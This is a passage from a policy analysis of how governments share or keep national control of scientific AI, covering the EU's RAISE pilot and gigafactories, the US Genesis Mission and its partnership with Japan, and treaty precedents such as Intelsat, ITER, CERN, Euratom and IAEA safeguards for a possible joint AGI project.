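Britain takes part in Horizon Europe and joined EuroHPC in 2024, but also has a national programme. In November 2025 the government published an AI for Science Strategy with up to £137 million in funding, more than the budget for RAISE's entire pilot. The strategy concentrates on engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. British researchers can also apply for time on the AI Research Resource, a national network that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The government has promised to expand the network's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

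EuroHPC's rules give Britain a good reason to build its own large scientific computer. EuroHPC cannot place one in Britain, so the government has to build one if it wants a machine under British legal control. British researchers can still use European machines when they qualify, and Britain would lose only that access if relations with the EU got worse.

Germany's and Britain's choices suggest that governments are most willing to share scientific AI when they can keep a complete national version of it. Both countries have kept the ability to train their own scientific models. A joint project with a monopoly would require much more of governments than EuroHPC has.

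### Two different ideas of a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, and their scientists share its accelerators. Many Europeans want something similar for AI, but they disagree on what it should build. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, says in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) that RAISE is "envisioned" as a CERN for AI.

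In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an institute, spread across several sites in Europe, that would offer computing, data and expertise to researchers in every field. RAISE follows this advice fairly closely. CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, has long wanted something more like CERN, with a central site where scientists from many countries would work together on large computers.

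The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a frontier laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose models and be open to some countries outside the EU. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, roughly 300 times the budget of the RAISE pilot.

The comparison with CERN fits the frontier laboratory better than it fits RAISE. Physicists share an accelerator because no single European country would pay for one that large, and half of one would be useless. The same is partly true of the biggest training runs, but most scientific models are much smaller. Helmholtz can train a climate model on half of JUPITER, and a laboratory in Spain can train another elsewhere, so a network with modest funds suits these models better than one expensive site.

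Unlike the joint project that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, neither version would stop anyone else from building frontier models. That makes both much easier to set up, but a European frontier laboratory would add another competitor to the race that a monopoly is supposed to end. Its supporters can answer that Europe would have more influence over international rules if it had its own frontier model, and that a public laboratory would have less reason than a company to cut corners. The first answer is stronger. The second is doubtful because governments would be funding the laboratory largely to catch up.

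RAISE avoids this problem mainly by being small. Its pilot could not pay for one competitive frontier model, whatever the portal calls it.

### Delays, sites and American chips

The gigafactories show how difficult sharing becomes when the sums are larger. In an earlier notice, EuroHPC JU expected the call to open in "February 2026 or later". It opened on July 30, with a deadline of November 12. The deadline later moved to December 3 for the large sites and to February 4, 2027, for the medium ones. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to finish their national budget procedures. Bidders who had already submitted tenders had to resubmit them.

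EuroHPC expects AI gigafactories to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so the first would open in the second half of 2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Solstice, the 100,000-GPU machine planned for Argonne, is due in 2027. Both dates may slip, but the Department of Energy could make its deal with Nvidia and Oracle without waiting for other governments, while EuroHPC needed 18 national governments to sign its procurement agreement.

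The countries also compete over location. EuroHPC expects the seven sites to be in at least seven member states, so most of the 18 signatories will not get a main site. A government promises money for a site on its own territory and owes nothing if none is selected there. This protects national taxpayers, but it also makes much of the "shared" funding conditional national funding. Smaller countries can improve their chances by bidding together. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports one such bid from Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton.

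EuroHPC's older rules spread supercomputers across countries by making a country that hosts a large one wait five years before it can bid for another. The gigafactories may instead favour existing hosts. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hinted that countries that already have AI Factories could get priority. This would probably save time, because those countries have trained staff and grid connections, but the others would be paying into a programme whose best sites are in other countries.

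Spreading the chips over seven sites does little harm to most scientific work, which consists of many separate jobs. It is worse for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place. The EU's political need to give many countries a share of the chips therefore suits domain AI much better than its ambition to build frontier models.

Almost none of this reduces Europe's dependence on American hardware. EuroHPC's mission is to use a European supply chain "as far as possible", yet JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips and Alice Recoque will use AMD's. The gigafactories' chips will also come from America, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that gigafactory builders could get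 the hardware they need.

Software is a similar problem. According to the strategy, scientists who cannot get enough public computing turn to private providers and become dependent on foreign companies' models. In response, it includes €70 million for large European models that can handle several kinds of data, which is very little for competing with the leading American developers. More public computing should help scientists who want to train their own domain models, but those who want the best general-purpose agent will probably keep buying it from an American company.

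This dependence would matter in negotiations over a joint project. If European governments insisted on keeping large AI programmes outside the project, the United States could pressure them by restricting chip exports. It would have less power over a programme that ran on the Chinese chips in Zhengzhou.

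## What the United States shares and what it keeps

The United States has more of what a joint project would need than any other country, so its conduct is the best available test of whether governments would insist on keeping scientific AI national. In the Genesis Mission's first year, the United States accepted one foreign partner, Japan, and promised to publish a scientific model that anyone could download. It gave no foreign government a say over its computers or data. Much of this caution comes from laws that predate the mission by decades.

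### Security and collaboration in the executive order

Executive Order 14363 contains far more on security than on foreign cooperation. In the text published in the Federal Register, section 3 requires the Secretary of Energy to run the platform in keeping with its "national security and competitiveness mission", which includes following the rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. Section 5 adds duties for the Secretary when working with outside partners.

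| Subject | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| Agreements | Write standard partnership terms, including terms for using data and sharing models |
| Ownership | Set policies on ownership, licences, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments |
| Data access | Apply "uniform and stringent" rules to outside users, covering classification, privacy and export controls |
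| Vetting | Set procedures that ensure the "highest standards" of vetting for users and collaborators |

These duties apply to American and foreign universities alike. The order names no banned countries and does not define a trustworthy partner, so the same text could support a fairly open platform or a very closed one. It also leaves the Secretary to settle ownership, which is difficult because American patent law accepts only humans as inventors. If an AI agent chooses the recipe for a new alloy and a robot makes it, the scientists in charge may struggle to show that any of them invented it.

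The executive order mentions foreign cooperation in only one sentence, which requires the president's science adviser to identify, "to the extent appropriate", opportunities for international collaboration that would support the mission. The order doesn't require anyone to take up those opportunities, sets no deadline, and doesn't include foreign partners among the topics for the Secretary's annual report. This is only weak evidence of reluctance to cooperate, since executive orders are instructions to American departments. But the order also opens with a "race for global technology dominance" and describes the federal government's scientific data sets as the largest collection in the world, which gives officials a reason to guard them.

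The Department of Energy has nonetheless prepared for foreign partners. Its *P3 team fact sheet* lists "international allies" among the outside groups that the department's partnerships team works with and helps connect to the platform. The team serves NNSA as well as the rest of the department.

### Older rules on secrets, visitors and exports

The order could not have relaxed the strictest rules, because Congress wrote them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, a category of information that Congress created in 1946. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The government long ago declassified much of what engineers know about civilian reactors. Information in the category is restricted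 from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, so people call it "born secret".

AI makes this rule harder to apply. A surrogate model trained on classified warhead simulations could reveal something about the warhead through its predictions, so the laboratories would almost certainly have to classify the model too. An agent that combines unclassified papers could in principle arrive at a restricted result that no official has reviewed.

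The Act lets the United States share some Restricted Data with allies under formal agreements. The conditions are strictest for help with weapon design, which can go only to a country that has already made substantial progress in developing its own nuclear weapons. Britain, which has had an agreement since 1958, qualifies, but Japan and Germany do not. Congress would have to change the law before a president could put American warhead models into an international project with Japan and Germany as full members.

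Even for unclassified work, DOE requires its laboratories to review and approve foreign citizens before they get access to non-public sites, information or technology. The review is stricter for citizens of countries that DOE considers sensitive. Since April 2025, Congress has also barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories, with some exceptions.

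These rules can apply to allies too. DOE added South Korea to its list of sensitive countries in early 2025, which meant extra review for visits and joint projects. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact*, reports that Livermore still signed a memorandum with the Korea Institute of Energy Research about a year later and that the two held workshops in March 2026. The institute's work includes hydrogen, batteries and solar power. So a weapons laboratory can work on unclassified subjects with foreigners from a listed country.

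Under US export controls, an organisation may need a licence before it sends certain software, equipment or technical information abroad. Showing that information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. The controls generally do not cover openly published research. DOE has separate rules for unclassified nuclear technology. Husch Blackwell's *The DOE Genesis Mission 293 Million Funding Opportunity*, a law firm's guide to the March 2026 call for proposals, warns applicants that export controls may apply to some projects.

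Suppose a materials scientist in Tokyo wants to use a model at Oak Ridge that predicts how steel ages inside a reactor. The laboratory would have to approve her access as a foreign citizen and then check what data the model was trained on. If the data came from published experiments, she would probably face few other obstacles. If it came from a company's confidential reactor design, DOE's nuclear technology rules could apply, though they are fairly lenient for Japan. The company would also have to agree. A model trained on both kinds of data is the difficult case, because nobody can easily remove what it learned from the confidential part. The platform is meant to combine data from many sources, so its managers will probably face this problem often.

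### American money and foreign colleagues

The rules for Genesis grants are stricter about institutions than about people. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), which explains the March call, confirms that a lead researcher does not have to be an American citizen or permanent resident. Team members need only the legal right to work where they will do the research.

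A foreign institution can join a team but can't lead it. If it wants DOE money, the application should show in detail that it has skills, resources and abilities that no potential American partner could offer. Partners who take no DOE money can also join, provided they make an intellectual contribution. A foreign laboratory whose own government pays for its work would therefore not seem to need to show that it offers something no American partner could.

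DOE's definition of a domestic organisation is surprisingly loose. The organisation must be in the United States, follow American law and take legal and financial responsibility for the award. The definition does not cover ownership, so on that test alone the American subsidiary of a foreign company could lead a project. The EU is stricter with its gigafactories, because European owners must control the lead companies. The American rule mainly protects DOE's money and its ability to enforce American law, and DOE seems fairly relaxed about where the scientists come from.

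### The agreement with Japan

Japan became the Genesis Mission's first international partner on June 4, 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) describes a plan for each country to contribute $500 million over five years, if their legislatures provide the money in future budgets. Eleven joint teams will bring together 12 of DOE's 17 national laboratories, one other DOE user facility and 12 Japanese research institutions. They will work on quantum information, fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and autonomous laboratories.

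Some of the projects already have partners. RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, will work with the University of Tokyo, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science and DOE laboratories on autonomous laboratories that use AI and robots. Another group, which includes Japan's high-energy physics organisation KEK and the J-PARC proton accelerator, will develop accelerator technology. American and Japanese physicists have worked together on accelerators for decades, and this part of the agreement continues that work.

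The list of subjects does not include weapons. DOE's announcement doesn't name the 12 laboratories, so they may include some of the three that design and maintain weapons, or all 12 may come from DOE's 14 other laboratories. Livermore's work with the Korean institute shows that a weapons laboratory could take part without sharing secrets.

The $1 billion is uncertain because the two governments signed a statement of intent, which normally creates no legal duty to pay. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) reports Gil's explanation that the sums reflect what each side contributes, including computers, data, facilities and expertise. Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years would give each team about $18 million a year, while the March call advertised at most about $5 million a year for a large project. But some of the $18 million may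 be time on computers that both countries would be running anyway.

The American half would average $100 million a year. That is little more than 1% of what the Office of Science spends, but more than a fifth of the roughly $468 million that the Senate's draft budget would allow for Genesis work in 2027. If all of it came from that sum, DOE would have to cut some domestic work, and members of Congress would probably notice.

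### Equal treatment and unequal machines

The joint teams will have access to DOE's supercomputers and to RIKEN's Fugaku. Japan seems to gain more AI computing from this exchange. Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, but it has no GPUs and is poorly suited to training large neural networks. DOE has Lux now and expects the much larger Solstice in 2027. The United States probably gains more from Japanese instruments and engineers than from Fugaku. RIKEN also runs SPring-8, a powerful X-ray source, and is working with Fujitsu and Nvidia on a successor to Fugaku.

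According to FedScoop, a provision in the statement of intent gives each country's researchers the same permissions and approvals as domestic researchers. An American university physicist has no right to see Restricted Data, so equal treatment would not give her Japanese colleague access either. A statement of intent also cannot override an export control law that treats people differently by citizenship. The provision most likely means that a Japanese member of a joint team can apply for computing time or use a laboratory instrument on the same terms as an American member, once the laboratory has approved them as a foreign visitor. This reading is an inference from the older rules, since officials have not explained the provision in public.

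Yasuyoshi Kakita, the vice-minister who spoke for Japan's science ministry at the signing, said that the two sides were still discussing how to handle and share important data. Sharing computers was easier to agree on, probably because a government can stop a foreign team's computing time at any moment but can't take back data the team has already copied. The most valuable data in fields such as materials and biotechnology may also belong partly to companies or hospitals, whose consent the governments would need.

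Japan has its own reasons to be careful. In *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (2026), RIKEN's president, Makoto Gonokami, welcomes the agreement as a way to practise a new kind of "AI sovereignty". By this he means that a country should look after its own research and company data, develop its own scientific AI and maintain a national computing system to support it, and then cooperate with others on that basis. He wants Japan to become indispensable to its partners, and scientific research to stay as open as possible while both sides protect confidential information.

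Japan joined the American programme while planning to keep a complete programme of its own, much as Germany and Britain have done in Europe. Gonokami sees no contradiction in this. He argues that no country can work out alone how to steer AI, and that researchers need to share infrastructure with like-minded countries. But the cooperation he describes depends on each country being able to make its own decisions, and a joint project with a monopoly would take some of those decisions away.

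The agreement also grew out of contacts between laboratories. RIKEN and Argonne signed a memorandum on AI for science in April 2024, a year and a half before the Genesis Mission existed. In January 2026, RIKEN (2026) announced a broader memorandum with Argonne, Fujitsu and Nvidia. It covers new computer designs, robotic experiments and open software that works on different machines. The four also plan to help set standards. These links made Japan an easy first partner, and a country without them would have to build many of them before its scientists could use a partnership.

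### Who might come next

Gil told reporters in June that he expected to announce more partners later in the year. He described the candidates as countries and institutions that are strong allies of the United States and share its values on scientific integrity and democracy. He said DOE did not want to "just generically sign pieces of paper".

Gil gave Italy some reason to hope when he said at a US-Italian technology meeting in Washington that the mission could include "a limited number of trusted partners" and mentioned Europe's shortage of computing power. Decode39's *Italy among the key players in the Genesis mission* treats this as an opening for Italy, which is strong in nuclear physics, materials science and supercomputing. But Gil did not name Italy, and his remark fell well short of an invitation.

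In October a much larger group of countries joined the United States in a much weaker commitment, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, led the declaration. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the other endorsers as Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

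The countries pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools, scientific data, computing infrastructure and experimental facilities. Each government could keep that pledge by buying a new computer for its own universities, even though the wording sounds close to what Japan got. Curry (2026), in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, considers the one-page text sensible and rather innocuous, because it commits the signatories to nothing specific. The list of signatories is broader than Gil's criteria would allow. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, for example, would have trouble meeting the test of democratic values.

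Even such a weak document drew objections in Europe. Rønning (2026), in *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ*, reported on October 22 that Norway had not decided whether to support it and that the president of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters wanted the government to refuse. After Germany signed, leading German research organisations also worried that money would move away from universities, political control would increase and academic freedom would weaken. European governments that want access to American computers may therefore meet resistance from the scientists who would use them.

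No country besides Japan appears to have joined the Genesis Mission by early December. The White House science office's list of announcements includes technology deals with Sweden in May and Finland in October, but no new Genesis partner. The list is weak evidence on its own, because it also omits the June agreement with Japan. Japan signed a technology deal with the United States in 2025, before it joined the mission, so Sweden and Finland could also be moving towards joining. South Korea's cooperation is still between individual laboratories, although its energy institute and the two American laboratories have chosen projects that fit both Genesis and K-Moonshot, South Korea's programme of 12 research missions.

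One partner in a year is a slower pace than Gil's remarks in June implied. DOE may be busy, or it may be waiting to see how the Japanese data talks end before offering other countries similar terms.

### What the record can show about a joint project

The partnership with Japan links two national programmes. Each government keeps its own machines, plans to pay its own share and could leave without giving anything up. This fits the claim that governments will insist on national control of scientific AI, but it is weak evidence, because nobody asked the United States to hand over a laboratory or offered it much in return. In a joint project, China and other rivals would also accept limits on frontier models. American officials might give up more for that than for time on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, but the Genesis Mission's first year does not show how much more.

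The record is useful for separating kinds of work, because the United States has very different reasons for sharing or withholding what it knows about particle accelerators, batteries and warheads.

#### Open basic science

The United States already shares most of this, for practical reasons. Large instruments are expensive, and each country has some that others lack. A citizenship rule would exclude many of the best researchers, who are foreign citizens, and DOE's call did not include one. Shared standards are another benefit. If a Japanese and an American laboratory store their measurements in the same format, they can train one model on both sets, and other countries have a reason to adopt that format too.

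DOE is now extending this openness to AI models. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme for open-weight scientific models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee. The model is broader than most that the laboratories build, since DOE wants it to support fields from fusion to biology and to serve as a base for both laboratory assistants and surrogate models.

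Contributors to the programme keep considerable control over their data. According to the Department of Energy (2026), applicants at first submit only descriptions of their material and state how others may handle it. Before accepting the material, reviewers check the rights to it, among other things. A model can therefore be public even when some of the data behind it is not, which resembles the Chinese practice of publishing models while restricting access to data.

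The openness also has a national purpose. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists increasing the supply of American open-weight models as one aim. It adds that laboratories may need to keep a particular version for years and run it on their own computers, without depending permanently on a company's online service. Another motive may be competition with Chinese laboratories, which already publish strong scientific models. An American alternative could keep foreign scientists using American tools. This motive is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the mission was described as part of a race when it began.

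On this evidence, the United States would probably be willing to do much of its open science inside an international project. It might be less willing to pay for one that it doesn't lead. The administration proposed a deep cut to American funding for the ITER fusion project while officials were arranging the partnership with Japan. It seems to prefer agreements with one country at a time, where it can choose the partner and the subjects. This is also an inference, and it rests on a budget request that Congress may reject.

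#### Science with commercial value

The agreement with Japan covers fusion, biotechnology and advanced materials, so the United States is willing to cooperate in fields that might make money, but it is more careful about who profits. The order requires policies on licences and trade secrets, and the grant rules favour American institutions. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities and small companies own what they invent with federal money. If they give another company the exclusive right to sell the invention in the United States, that company must normally manufacture it mostly there.

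The economic argument for keeping control is easy to understand but weaker than it looks. Taxpayers paid for decades of experiments, and a foreign competitor could train a model on the results in a few weeks. But much of the data is of little use until someone cleans it and compares it with other measurements, and a partner with similar records can make both collections more valuable. A surrogate model of a fusion device, for example, should become more reliable if it is trained on data from Japanese tokamaks as well as American ones.

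Joint teams will probably share early research, methods and general software, while each country and its companies keep manufacturing data, detailed designs and anything close to a product. No American rule states this division, and the data talks with Japan could prove this prediction wrong. If the two governments agree to pool commercially sensitive data from the joint projects, the case for a broad national exception would look considerably weaker.

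This category is harder to predict because the companies own the general-purpose models that the platform relies on. DOE could not promise a foreign partner access to those models without the companies' consent. A company might welcome thousands of new users in Japan but still refuse to let a foreign laboratory hold a copy of its model's weights.

#### Weapons work

The evidence that the United States keeps its nuclear weapons work to itself is fairly direct. The Atomic Energy Act stops the government from sharing weapon designs with most countries, and DOE doesn't list weapons among the subjects of its one foreign partnership. The usual arguments for sharing hardly apply either. An ally could help pay for a simulation, but the United States would be permanently giving away information that could help another state build or defeat a nuclear weapon. Distrust of China and Russia is another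 reason for secrecy, though American law would keep most weapons information even from Japan.

Any American government would almost certainly demand an exception for weapons AI before it joined a project with a monopoly. It is harder to say how much else the exception would cover, because civilian and weapons research share a platform and often the same methods. An exception for whole laboratories would also cover Livermore's battery research with South Korea. An exception for weapons projects alone would be hard to verify, because foreign inspectors would need to see enough of the classified work to confirm that it was about weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act would bar them from seeing most of it.

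## How earlier international projects treated national programmes

An American demand to exempt weapons AI would have precedents. In 1971 the members of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, agreed that its rules would not apply to separate satellites used only for national security. European governments kept military work out of CERN and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allow countries to exempt submarine fuel. National programmes have also continued alongside civilian projects, as the countries building the ITER fusion reactor together still do their own fusion research at home.

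| | What members pooled | What they kept | Who checked the boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | A satellite network, its costs and its profits | Domestic, regional, specialised and military satellites | Intelsat reviewed separate systems beforehand, except military ones | Near-monopoly for over a decade; private company since 2001 |
| ITER | One experimental reactor and what they learn from building it | National fusion programmes | Members declare their own inventions | Reactor years late; national research continues |
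| CERN | Particle accelerators and published results | National laboratories, military research, sensitive information | Each government judges its own security interests | Europe's main centre for particle physics |
| Euratom | Fuel supply, ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium, inspections | Materials and sites for defence | Inspectors with the power to get court orders | French and British weapons work stayed outside |
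| IAEA inspections | Checks on peaceful nuclear work | Military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors | The country and the IAEA agree terms first | Largely untested |

Only Intelsat came close to a monopoly on building and running a technology, so its exceptions are the most useful ones to study.

### Intelsat and its rivals

Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971, United Nations Treaty Series), Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use, and every user paid the same rate for the same type of service. The aim, according to the preamble, was "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system". Members could still run other satellites under Article XIV, on conditions that depended on what the satellites were for.

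| Purpose of the separate satellites | What a member had to do first | What Intelsat assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services, such as telephone and television | Consult the Board of Governors | Interference with Intelsat's frequencies and orbits |
| International public services, including regional networks | Inform and consult the Assembly, where all member states sat | Interference, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and any threat to direct links between members |
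| Specialised services, such as weather observation and radio navigation | Inform the Assembly | Interference |
| National security only | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the strictest of these procedures led only to a recommendation, which Intelsat had to issue within six months. The Assembly could expel a member that broke its obligations, but it is unclear whether ignoring an unfavourable recommendation would have counted as a breach. Intelsat's director general argued that members might also have a general duty not to defeat the organisation's purpose.

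These conditions were a compromise. According to Schwartz's *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (1986), the United States wanted members to promise not to use any other satellites for international public services. A group led by France wanted to allow regional networks, partly because it thought Intelsat was awarding too few contracts outside the United States. The American position weakened when the United States proposed separate satellites for its own domestic traffic. According to a 1985 order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, negotiators chose "significant" economic harm as a middle ground between "substantial" and "any" harm, and never defined the term. The Japanese space agency JAXA has republished the order.

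By 1986 Intelsat had reviewed six separate international systems, including a European network, an Arab one and Algeria's use of the Soviet Intersputnik satellites, and found no significant harm in any of them. The individual findings look reasonable, since the European and Arab networks would divert little traffic and the Palapa satellites linked remote places in Southeast Asia where using Intelsat would have been uneconomical. But Intelsat mainly compared its costs with and without the traffic of the system under review, so it could miss the combined damage from several systems that were each harmless alone. The director general proposed new criteria, including a ceiling on diverted traffic. The Board did not adopt them when it met in June 1985, and the United States opposed fixed numerical tests.

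By then the United States had changed its position. Its Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which began the push for a global network, had reserved the right to create additional systems if the national interest required them. President Reagan invoked the act, without needing to renegotiate the treaty, in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984, Reagan Library). He declared separate international systems "required in the national interest" and promised to consult Intelsat about them.

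The FCC began to authorise American rivals to Intelsat in 1985 but barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, to protect Intelsat's main source of income. Operators had to write the ban into their leases and sales contracts, and foreign authorities had to agree to enforce it. Customers with private switchboards had to set them to block forbidden calls and file a sworn statement. The government admitted that no such system could be "air-tight".

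The ban did not last, as Intelsat repeatedly accepted that rivals could offer more services without significantly harming it, and the FCC relaxed the rules each time. In *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, expected the last American restrictions to end by January 1997.

Rival satellites were only part of the reason for Intelsat's decline, though. Article XIV protected Intelsat only from other satellites, and it faced strong competition for telephone traffic from fibre-optic cables, which had no echo or delay. Cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. American satellite rivals could carry little telephone traffic. American rules left them fairly free to compete in transoceanic television, but Intelsat was still dominant there in 1996.

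Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reasonably considers early Intelsat a success. Intelsat covered the whole world within five years, and Forethought calls its own proposal "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat ran into trouble when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, because its equal-price rule forced it to charge less in poor countries too. According to Hecker's *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005), decision-makers within Intelsat also thought the organisation responded too slowly to the market. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001.

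### ITER's rules on inventions

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They share the cost of one very large reactor in southern France, mostly by building parts at home and shipping them there. None had to give up its own fusion programme to join. For example, the United States still has its DIII-D device, and China has Huanliu-3.

ITER's members had to agree on who could use the technology. Slides by ITER (2013) distinguish between background intellectual property, which a member developed before the agreement or outside its scope, and generated intellectual property, which comes out of the project's work. Members must identify any background technology they use and declare what they generate. If a Japanese institute improves its existing design for a superconducting cable while making ITER's magnets, the original design is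 background property and the improvement is generated property.

Members may have to share both kinds. The terms depend on the intended use, according to ITER's *Intellectual property*. For publicly funded fusion research, members license technology to one another without charge and cannot later withdraw the licence (ITER). Companies that want to build commercial power plants need commercial agreements. Members may use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes, but they may use technology they developed independently as they wish.

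A member therefore has some reason to develop its most valuable ideas outside the project, where it does not have to share them. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the rules rely largely on members to declare their inventions. National programmes also compete with the project for money, which is easier to see. The United States' 2027 budget request proposed moving money from ITER to domestic fusion technology, and nothing in the licensing rules would prevent this.

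### CERN's lack of a monopoly

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. Members should help CERN exchange scientific information, but a government may withhold anything it considers sensitive for its security, and nobody reviews that judgement.

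The convention also protects national laboratories by requiring CERN to cooperate with them and, as far as its aims allow, to avoid duplicating their research. The laboratories have no duty to avoid duplicating CERN's research. Members choose which of CERN's programmes to join and pay only for those, but each must join at least one basic programme.

CERN still came to dominate European particle physics. Britain closed its two big particle physics accelerators in the late 1970s, partly to afford its share of CERN's newest machine. DESY, the German laboratory in Hamburg, shut down its last large collider in 2007. Both countries kept their laboratories, which moved on to other work, such as running X-ray sources. No treaty required these closures, but CERN's machines were better than anything a single European country wanted to pay for, and physicists preferred to use them.

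This suggests that a shared laboratory can win without a ban, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a "CERN for AI". But CERN never had to compete with companies already building better accelerators. A public AI laboratory would start behind several private developers, whose customers pay for the next model.

### Euratom's inspectors and the military exception

Euratom's members gave up much more control. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the community secures the supply of nuclear fuel, owns "special fissile materials" such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and checks that users do not divert them.

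Its inspectors may enter at any time and see the places, data and people they need for their checks. If someone refuses, the European Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and get approval afterwards. Penalties for companies range from a warning to the loss of their nuclear material.

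Article 84 exempts material for military use from these checks, but only while it is being specially processed for that purpose and after it goes into a military establishment under an operational plan. Before that processing starts, inspectors treat all material alike, whatever its intended use. The exemption is fairly narrow, because a government cannot use it to hide an ordinary fuel plant from inspectors merely by saying that some of the fuel will end up in a warhead.

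In practice the exception is wider. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302* notes that the detailed inspection rules left out whole installations that France and Britain had assigned to defence. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether. According to the UN environmental law database InforMEA, the Commission had complained that Britain did not tell it about plans to dismantle a military reactor in London. The dispute was about radioactive waste, which could affect neighbouring countries and has little to do with weapon design. Governments justified the exception by the need for military secrecy, but it also exempted them from an environmental duty.

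Euratom did not prevent its members from building nuclear weapons. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, two years after the treaty took effect.

### Submarine fuel and the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for every member except five recognised nuclear powers. The other members accept IAEA inspections of the nuclear material in all their "peaceful nuclear activities", a phrase IDN quotes from the agency's standard agreement. The treaty does not ban military reactors, such as those on submarines, where a navy would not want inspectors.

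Under paragraph 14 of the standard agreement, a country that wants to use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose must first arrange with the IAEA to suspend inspections of it (VCDNP, 2023). The country must confirm that it will not use the material for weapons, and it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

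Carlson (2021) points out that the ban on weapons still applies to submarine fuel, but inspectors may be unable to check that the country is obeying it.

Australia is likely to be an important test, because it plans to get nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated in 2023 estimates that the submarines will need two tonnes or more of weapons-grade uranium. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so two tonnes would be enough for more than 70. The paper notes that nobody had experience of suspending inspections in this way. Another critical paper, which the IAEA circulated in 2025, calls the programme unprecedented.

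The arrangement nevertheless has one useful feature. Even while inspectors cannot see the fuel, they know how much of it there should be.

### Why copying makes AI harder

Counting uranium can reveal a theft because the stolen material is missing from the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there can't tell how many copies exist elsewhere. A copy of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

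This changes what happens when a country leaves. An Intelsat member could withdraw with three months' notice, but the satellites stayed with the organisation, and a country that leaves CERN cannot take a share of the accelerators with it. A country that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would keep much of what it had joined for. It would miss later models, but it could train its copy further.

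ITER's licences would be especially risky for frontier models, because a country that receives a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, while building a working reactor from ITER's designs would still take many years and billions of dollars. Intelsat is a better guide. Its members bought communications capacity without taking possession of the satellites, much as AI companies now sell access to models they run on their own computers.

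That would reduce the number of copies but not remove the risk of theft. A commenter on a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that keeping the technology inside a multinational project would be hard or impossible, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought leaves the question to future work. The objection is serious, but it applies to some extent to every developer. A joint project would be worse than a private company mainly if it gave the weights to many governments, or let many of them send staff to work with the weights directly.

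### One machine, many uses

A computing cluster can train a climate model one month and a general-purpose model the next. Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne, should have about as many chips as a large European gigafactory, so it too could reach the limit in Forethought's draft treaty within months. A government could build such a machine for permitted science and later use it for a forbidden training run without adding any chips.

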